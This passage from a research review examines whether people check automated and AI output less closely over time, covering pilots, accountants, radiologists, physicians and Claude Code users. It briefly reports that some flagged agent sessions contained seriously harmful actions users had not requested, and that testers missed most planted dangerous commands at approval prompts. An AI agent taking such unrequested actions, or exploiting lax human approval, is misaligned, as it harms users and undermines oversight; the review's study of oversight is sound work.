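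Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) tested for decay more directly. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. Giving up flying altogether is more drastic than supervising an autopilot, but both studies suggest that cognitive skills fade sooner than manual ones. If so, a pilot who still handles the aircraft smoothly might not realise that their navigation has got worse.

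### How an accounting firm forgot part of its job

The best-known aviation studies test people in simulators, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss of skill in a real workplace. The researchers were asking about automation in general at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees when they found experienced accountants struggling with fixed asset management, which accountants are supposed to know. This work includes calculating how much value a client's buildings, vehicles and machines lose each year. It is difficult in that country because the accounting rules differ from the tax rules.

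In 2008 the firm bought a program that did the calculations and produced a finished tax report. The program largely eliminated the errors that used to prompt questions from the tax office. The accountants gradually stopped examining the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant pasted in the answer that the program suggested. The program could show how it had reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked.

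The firm tried to preserve the knowledge by sending one employee to outside courses and having that person train the others. But it only encouraged the rest to attend outside training, and one accountant recalled not paying attention during the internal sessions. Nobody assessed the accountants' skills. While the program was running, the reports were correct and the work was quick, so neither the accountants nor their managers had any sign that something was wrong.

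In 2015, after about seven years, the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that could not do this work, not realising how much the staff depended on the old one. The employee with the training left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between depreciation for tax and depreciation for accounting, because the program had always done it. One accountant said they "didn't even know" this needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to correct the reports.

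The accountants then retrained themselves with old client files, manuals, workshops and compulsory courses. By the middle of 2017 their skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. Relying on the program made the accountants complacent, so they paid less attention to the work and lost skill. Losing skill made the work harder to do by hand and the program more attractive. A similar circle developed at the level of the firm, because the program's good results gave managers little reason to enforce training.

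This was partly never-skilling as well as deskilling, because two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points that a senior colleague once knew. The evidence comes from people's recollections in interviews, with no tests of skill, and only four of those interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. It also comes from a single firm where the loss came to light, so it does not establish how often such losses happen elsewhere.

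The program hardly ever made a mistake, and the trouble started only when the managers took it away, so relying on it for seven years may have been quite sensible. Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, presents the case as a warning about AI, but accountants who relied in the same way on an AI that makes mistakes would have been sending wrong reports to the tax office all along.

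### Automatic records in the operating theatre

Anaesthetists used to write down a patient's vital signs by hand throughout an operation. Computers can now copy the readings from the monitors. This might make anaesthetists complacent, since they have less reason to look at numbers they no longer write down. The 2026 guideline *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research* still lists focus on the animal as an advantage of manual records, although they take longer to keep.

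Studies of anaesthetists have not found the expected loss of attention. According to *Effect of automatic record keeping on vigilance and record keeping time* (1995), automatic recording had no significant effect on vigilance. It also freed up little time, because badly designed equipment took up the time anaesthetists saved on charting.

Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial with 20 anaesthetists at a hospital in Hong Kong, reported in *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*. Each took over a simulated leg amputation for 45 minutes, with either automatic or handwritten records. The trial found no significant difference on its main measures, which were how accurately the anaesthetists detected changes, how well they understood the patient's situation and how heavy the work felt.

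With ten people in each group, a trial like this would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. It also did not measure skill after years of automatic records. Still, there is good reason to expect little harm, because the computer took over the copying while the anaesthetist still had to interpret the readings and decide what to do. Bainbridge had already noticed that people can write numbers in a log without taking them in, so anaesthetists may lose little by giving up the log. The accounting program, by contrast, took over the part of the job that required expertise.

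Anaesthesia staff disagree about whether digital records make them less vigilant. In interviews for *Anaesthesia personnels' perspectives on digital anaesthesia information management systems*, ten participants thought that they did, while four said that the records left them more attention for the patient. Some held both views. The complaints included typing, screens and system errors, which suggests that poor design was partly to blame. Poor design can distract staff from the patient even if they never become complacent.

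### How far aviation resembles work with AI

Aviation is unusually good at detecting when someone's skill has slipped. Casner and colleagues could take away one system at a time in a realistic simulator and measure the results against exact standards. Airline pilots return for recurrent training, and regulators limit how long they can go without practice. Pilots also tend to notice their mistakes. A pilot who flies too slowly feels the controls shake within seconds, whereas a dermatologist who wrongly accepts a "benign" label may never find out.

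Much office and clinical work with AI has none of these safeguards. It is more like the work at the accounting firm, which discovered the problem by accident. Workers' skills could therefore decline further than pilots' do before anyone notices.

It is harder to say which skills would decline. A doctor performing a colonoscopy has to steer the instrument and recognise adenomas on the screen. The aviation studies suggest that doctors would keep their steering skills. Their ability to recognise adenomas might or might not decline, because it depends on both judgement and practised visual search. Pilots had trouble with the judgement needed to diagnose a failed instrument, but they kept their skill at visually scanning a cockpit panel.

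AI's uneven performance may not protect against complacency, even though people in the complacency experiments supervised software better when its reliability varied. They were looking for a needle on a gauge that had moved off centre. A chatbot may answer one question correctly and the next one wrongly in the same confident prose, and a user who can't tell the answers apart won't learn from the variation that they need to pay attention.

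The pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if training emphasizes manual skills less. Their results therefore offer little reassurance about trainees who use AI from the start.

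## Experiments on how closely people check AI output

Researchers can plant errors in AI advice and count how many people accept them. In many experiments, that count is the only evidence of how closely people checked. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, counted a radiology resident as showing automation bias if their answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. But a resident who looked at the scan again and changed their mind would get the same score as one who never looked.

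In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they changed their rating of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) after seeing an AI's output. About equally often, they said that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked or that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI.

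To measure how closely people check AI output, researchers have to record behavior such as reading time, eye movements or which sources people open. To find out whether people check less closely as using the AI becomes a habit, they also have to follow the same people over many trials while the AI's accuracy stays the same, and hardly any experiment does both.

### Eye movements and reading time

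Troya and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy while they watched 29 video clips, once with computer-aided detection (CADe) and once without. The software spotted polyps in a median of 1.2 seconds. The participants were barely faster with it (about 2.9 seconds) than without it (3.0 seconds). With the software on, their eyes travelled a shorter distance, and they more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp.

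A shorter gaze path might mean a worse search. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025) note in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* that doctors who spend more time looking at the edges of the screen find more adenomas. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* describes a similar correlation among 18 endoscopists. However, looking at the edges may be a result of skill rather than the cause of better detection, and software that marks polyps may also spare people some unnecessary searching.

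Du-Crow and colleagues (2020) tested whether people search less thoroughly when they know that a computer will help them afterwards. They asked 52 non-experts to look for clusters of tiny specks in artificial mammograms, and tracked the eyes of 48 of them. Eye tracking showed that participants expecting computer prompts looked at less of the image before the prompts appeared. But they found the clusters that the computer failed to mark about as often as when they worked without it, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

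Du-Crow and colleagues worried that people search carelessly at first because they expect the prompts to catch what they miss. Later experiments, in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, give some reason to doubt that this does much harm. Participants who searched a mammogram alone and then saw the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, with few additional false alarms. However, they missed more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly (11% against 6%).

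Reading time is just as hard to interpret, because AI can let readers look less or give them one more thing to look at. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the mean time for a double reading of a mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13 when radiologists had AI support. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell by 7%, while their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose by 28%. An earlier study that the paper cites found the opposite effect on time, with readers taking 63 seconds without AI and 72 with it.

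### What experience protects against

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

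*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. The table shows how readers did in the two experiments, by experience level.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans called normal, no AI | The same scans called normal, false AI mark |
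|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected radiologists only against the false aneurysms. Each percentage in that experiment is based on just 30 readings. Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The difference may be because a marked aneurysm gives an expert a particular spot to inspect, whereas a BI-RADS rating is a judgement about the whole image. If so, experience would protect experts less when an AI wrongly reports no abnormality.

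The three groups in the mammogram study did almost equally well when the AI was right. A hospital that looked only at assisted performance could not have told which radiologists were able to catch an error.

The mammogram figures compare how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, but don't show how well they would have done alone. Beginners may have found the mammograms with wrong suggestions hard anyway, so some of their steep fall may reflect lack of skill rather than deference. The figures also don't show that the ten correct suggestions made the radiologists less careful, because every radiologist saw them.

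### Doctors given flawed advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest recent trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. In it, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

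The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% vs. 90.5%). About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone took it. There was also no group without AI, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial therefore can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Checking was inferred from the answers, so a physician who looked up a recommendation and still got the case wrong counts the same as one who copied it.

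In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) show how a check can itself go wrong. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. Then they saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

The AI raised physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it.

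It was sensible to take the sources seriously, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support for its answer, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But apparent support also made the AI's remaining errors more convincing. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so physicians who already found a wrong answer plausible may also have been readier to see support for it. And because the physicians had to rate the sources, the study shows how well a check works but not how often doctors would choose to make one.

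Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians would have done much better if they had copied its answers. They spent about as long on each case with the model (519 seconds) as without it (565 seconds), so there was no clear sign that they were rushing.

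### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

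In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. Those working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

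People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The chatbot did a lot of harm, but much less than this figure suggests, because people often reach the same wrong answers by themselves. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done equally well, then for every 100 puzzles on which they consulted a faulty chatbot, it added about 27 errors to the 54 or so they would have made anyway.

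More worryingly, participants with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more faulty answers.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether rewards and feedback would help people catch more of the chatbot's mistakes. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious. This fits the idea that people without the rewards and feedback were putting in less effort than they could. But even with both, people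 accepted most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't show how much the rewards and the feedback each contributed to the improvement.

All of this evidence of surrender is based on whether people accepted the AI's errors. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. But some of these people may have worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

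The participants may also have been acting reasonably. Outside the feedback group, nobody told them whether the chatbot was right, and those who had found ordinary chatbots good at puzzles had some reason to trust this one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) identifies the fact that following AI advice is usually rational as a central obstacle to research on reliance. Its experiments used questions that the model nearly always answered wrongly. People given AI advice became less willing to admit that they did not know, even when they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

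### Does acceptance grow with use?

If checking declines through habit, people should accept more of an AI's answers the longer they use it, even if its accuracy never changes. But a rise in acceptance would not prove that habit is the cause, because someone who starts out too suspicious of a reliable AI ought to accept more of its answers after seeing that they are usually right.

The best test so far is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which varied both the AI's accuracy and whether people found out the right answers. In its first two experiments, 251 students each had five conversations with GPT-4.5 about questions they had already answered. The AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

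| AI's record in the first four conversations | First, with feedback | Fourth, with feedback | Fifth, with feedback | Fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% | 89% |

The student had been unsure about the fifth question and was therefore easier to persuade, so the last two columns are not directly comparable with the others. People adjusted to the AI's record only when they had feedback. Without it, acceptance did not change systematically over the conversations, so exposure to the AI did not by itself make people more accepting.

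However, trust mostly started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and gain trust in a helpful AI. In the first conversation of a later experiment with 386 online participants, those who received feedback accepted a GPT-5 adviser's answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them. Those whose adviser was right in all of the first four conversations accepted its answer 90% of the time in the last, which was not a significant rise. An unplanned comparison that adjusted for how often the AI argued for the correct answer did find an increase, from 74% to 90%, but the increase became uncertain with a different baseline.

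Feedback showing that an AI has been right can make people more likely to accept its first error. In another experiment, with 420 students, the AI argued in the last conversation for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and felt 95% sure of. Of those who had seen feedback confirming that the AI was right four times, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had seen no feedback. The students who saw feedback were responding to good evidence about the AI.

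Students without feedback also seem to have noticed errors that they didn't act on. Those whose AI had always been wrong rated it as wrong more often than those whose AI had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but accepted its final answer just as readily.

These results favour learning from evidence over habit as an explanation, but they test habit only weakly. Conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes, so participants spent only about six minutes with the AI. Many probably already had habits from earlier AI use. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day. The high trust people showed in the first conversation might itself come from long exposure to AI.

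Accepting most of an AI's advice can also be the best policy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Someone who overrode it at random would reject three right answers for every wrong one. Showing the AI's advice in more detail changed how often people followed it, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Unless people can tell the two apart, making them more sceptical will tend to make them less accurate.

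The strongest sign that people check less closely over time when a system's accuracy stays constant is still the drop after ten minutes in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, but watching gauges is a fairly different task from reading an AI's diagnosis.

Most studies that last for weeks have measured something other than how closely people check AI output. Participants in *Tailored to you* rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, but these ratings do not show whether they checked its answers. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people discussed news items with an AI in three sessions over four weeks, and the researchers tracked how well they judged news without the AI. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) calls for studies that repeatedly record what people do with AI, including whether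 they verify its output.

No one appears to have properly tested whether habit determines how often people check AI output. To do so, researchers would give people the same AI, with a fixed error rate, for several weeks and record how often they opened the sources behind its answers. The researchers would then announce that the AI had become less reliable. People who had been weighing the evidence would start checking more, while people acting out of habit would carry on as before.

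### From volunteers to professionals

Most participants in the puzzle and conversation experiments were students or paid online volunteers, who lost little by being wrong. Professionals such as doctors and accountants have more at stake, and Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that this should make them check more carefully. But participants in that experiment also got instant feedback, which many professionals lack.

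The direction of the effect probably carries over, since wrong advice also misled the radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan. Physicians also deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, according to research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The size of the effect in these experiments may depend on how often the AI was wrong. Researchers planted errors in 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study, and in about half of the advice in the flawed-advice trial and the puzzles. With a more reliable tool, professionals would miss fewer errors in total but might catch a smaller share of the errors it made, as in the luggage experiment. An experiment with a high error rate could therefore overstate the overall harm from an AI and understate how likely people are to miss any given error.

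*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring results from a trial in working clinics. Researchers tested whether physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments as their own by training a classifier to distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two groups' notes showed no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians checked the chatbot's output, because they could have ignored it.

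## Usage records of how experienced users supervise AI

Most experiments on checking last no more than an hour or two, but companies that sell AI systems have logs of what their customers do over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude. Some come from Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on auto-approve. The rest come from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software.

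| What Anthropic measured | Groups compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions on full auto-approve | Users with under 50 sessions; users with 750 | about 20% | over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | Users with about 10 sessions; more experienced users | 5% | about 9% |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | August 2025; December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
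| Actions on the public interface with some human involvement | Simplest tasks; complex tasks | 87% | 67% |

A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops working. Only the first two rows compare users by experience. The third row covers a period when Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. On the public interface, Anthropic can't see how long each person has used Claude, so the last row shows only that people are involved less often in hard tasks, such as writing a compiler, than in one-line edits.

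### Habit, or a different way of supervising

These figures could mean that after approving hundreds of harmless actions, users start approving out of habit without reading the prompts, and eventually turn the prompts off.

The usage records could also mean that users learn to supervise differently, watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for an agent's user, in order of decreasing involvement: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this reading, experienced users move from approver to observer.

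Anthropic leans towards the second interpretation, because users interrupt more often as they approve less often. Programmers can also test the finished code and compare it with the previous version, which may show them more than a list of commands would.

However, interruptions are only partly a sign of checking. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input.

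The logs don't count missed errors, so they aren't enough to determine which of the two readings is correct. Two users who both auto-approve 40% of their sessions and interrupt 9% of their turns would score the same on Anthropic's measures, even if one tests the finished code and catches eight of every ten mistakes while the other barely looks at it and catches two.

The difference between new and experienced users may also reflect who keeps using the product. Suppose that 80 of 100 new users always approve each action themselves and 20 always use auto-approve. If 20 of the first group and 15 of the second stay for 750 sessions, the share on auto-approve rises from 20% to 43% although nobody has changed their behaviour. The actual long-term users were unusual, because the analysis was published five months after 19 September 2025 and covered only people who signed up after that date, so anyone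 with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

The default setting probably contributed too. Everyone started with approval prompts, so people who would have preferred auto-approve from the start had to find it first.

Claude was also improving, which may have left less to correct. Whether this explains the drop in interventions among Anthropic's staff depends on how often Claude succeeded at first. If its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, slightly more than the 39% drop in interventions. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, and staff intervened much less often per failure. This comparison is rough because the intervention figure also covers easier tasks.

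Anthropic studied its own product, and it benefits if customers feel safe giving Claude more freedom. It also used Claude to classify the data. Staff checked a sample by hand and found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the figures of 87% and 67% are upper bounds.

Anthropic (2026) describes a later pilot programme in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations and were free to publish inconvenient results. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and they saw only the totals, not the conversations themselves. A Stanford group found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim, but this is an average over all users, with no trend by experience.

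### What happens at the approval prompt

Six months after the first analysis, Anthropic published evidence that approving each step is often a weak check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many do so by reflex. The article argues for replacing most of these prompts with an automated checker, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasize how weak human approval is.

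Approving 97% of actions would be sensible if 97% of them were fine. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they do not accept everything. However, a plan also contains much more to disagree with than a single command does.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts bypassed. Anthropic gives these figures for users as a whole, so they don't show whether long-term users had loosened their settings more than newcomers.

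More frequent interruptions don't prove that experienced users intervene more, because a user who approves each step can stop Claude by rejecting an action, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt it. Suppose each turn brings three approval prompts and the 3% rejection rate applies to them at random. Users then reject something in about 9% of turns. If a fifth of sessions switch to auto-approve, about the difference between new and experienced users, rejections disappear from about 2% of all turns. Interruptions rise by four percentage points, so users stop Claude more often in total. With ten prompts per turn, rejections disappear from about 5% of all turns, so users stop Claude less often in total.

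Anthropic also ran a test with a known error. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They caught the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That fall resembles the one in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, where people caught fewer faults after the first ten minutes. It is the most direct evidence in these records that repeated approval weakens checking. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall is measured across different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a destructive command would do them no harm. And the decline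 happened within one session, so it could be fatigue that disappears by the next morning rather than a lasting habit.

Usage records show that harmful actions do get past manual approval, but they don't measure how often users miss them. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because the sample included only flagged sessions.

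From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several Claude Code plans started in the automated mode by default, so a future rise in auto-approval among experienced users would be hard to compare with the rise in the February analysis.

### Coding sessions that outsiders can inspect

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. Although about 69% of the data came from Claude Code, other researchers can read these sessions, unlike Anthropic's private logs.

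Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over time. This doesn't contradict the rise that Anthropic found, because the stable rate is a trend by calendar date. New users kept joining, which could hide an increase among longer-term users.

Interruptions are also only a small part of supervision. After about 46% of prompts, once the agent had finished, users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did so about as often when the agent wrote virtually all of the code. Users who left the coding to the agent were evidently still paying attention, although some may have reported failures only because the program crashed.

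Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to the project rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. In these sessions, users kept 65% of the lines that the agent wrote, compared with 56% when the user and the agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

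The same data contain a partial count of missed errors. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner on the saved code and found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 when people wrote it all.

The users who delegated most let through more weaknesses per line of code. But the scan can't show whether the agent made more errors in those sessions or the users caught fewer. Delegated projects may also have been harder to secure. The comparison is between ways of working, so it doesn't show whether a given user lets more weaknesses through after months of practice.

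### Review of AI-written code

When an agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, programmers have a second chance to catch errors by reviewing it before it is accepted. Public projects keep these reviews for years, so the reviews should show whether scrutiny declines.

Studies conflict on whether, on average, people review AI-generated code more than human-written code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and took about as long to review them as people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review by people than human-written code did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's but drew more comments, though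 both effect sizes were negligible.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though maintainers may have read some of that code without leaving a comment. A recorded approval doesn't prove careful reading either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the more demanding developers found monitoring an agent, the more strongly they agreed that they approved code they did not fully understand.

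Developers seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work without checking it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked merged pull requests written by agents. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the steady rate for human-written pull requests.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, which followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. The second trend bears more directly on habit, because a project can require more reviews while each reviewer becomes less careful. But the agents' code may also have improved, which would have given reviewers less to comment on.

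Both trends could be true at once. Suppose reviewers in mid-2025 examined half of the agents' changes and caught 60% of the errors in them, or 30% of all errors. If they examined 86% of changes by early 2026, they would still catch more than 30% of all errors as long as they caught more than about 35% of those in the changes they examined. Reviewers could therefore catch more errors overall while checking each change somewhat less carefully.

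The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work therefore has a higher rate of independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but a lower rate if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

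### How clinicians edit AI drafts

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the clinician is supposed to correct before signing. Two large studies of these scribes compare clinicians' early and later behaviour.

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, followed 1,868 physicians at a large US health network from May 2024 to November 2025. Physicians left about 80 to 90% of the AI's text unchanged throughout, with no obvious trend in the raw figures. But when Aslim and colleagues modelled the effect of experience, they found that physicians accepted a larger share of the text the longer they used the AI. Physicians were also more likely to keep an AI note than in their first month, by about 5 percentage points in months two to five and 12 points in months six to twelve. Aslim and colleagues call this "deepening reliance".

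People can come to rely more on AI for good reasons. The physicians recorded more audio per note as they gained experience, and may have learned to talk in a way that gave the AI scribe better material. Aslim and colleagues did not measure errors in the signed notes, so they could not test whether physicians were overlooking more of them.

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in editing among 1,295 clinicians in Sweden. When clinicians edited a note, the median time from first edit to last was 84.0 seconds in their first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The share of notes with no edits also barely changed, from 42.4% to 41.2%.

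This is a well-powered null result on editing, but it came from a system that encouraged clinicians to keep reviewing. The software required a review period before clinicians could transfer a note, and managers could monitor how often clinicians edited. The clinicians had also received about five hours of training. Some authors were affiliated with the scribe's maker, although the person who ran the statistics was not.

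Sanmark and colleagues could not tell what happened to the unedited notes in the Swedish data. Clinicians may have accepted them as they were, edited them later in the medical record or thrown them away. If clinicians had gradually moved from discarding poor drafts to accepting them unread, the share of unedited notes would not have changed.

Editing is also different from checking. A physician can read a correct draft closely and change nothing, or tidy the style of a flawed one without noticing a wrong dose. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed details that can be relevant but make a note harder to read, such as a patient's transport needs. These edits take effort without correcting a mistake. The scribe in the US study lets physicians highlight part of a note to see the matching passage of the transcript.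 Logging how often they did so would measure checking far better than counting changed words.

Most other studies of AI drafts report only averages. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by editing style and found only four who accepted drafts with almost no changes. Neither result shows whether the lightest editors had always edited so little or came to edit less over time. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in 14 US emergency departments spent about as long editing AI-assisted notes as their own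 conventional ones.

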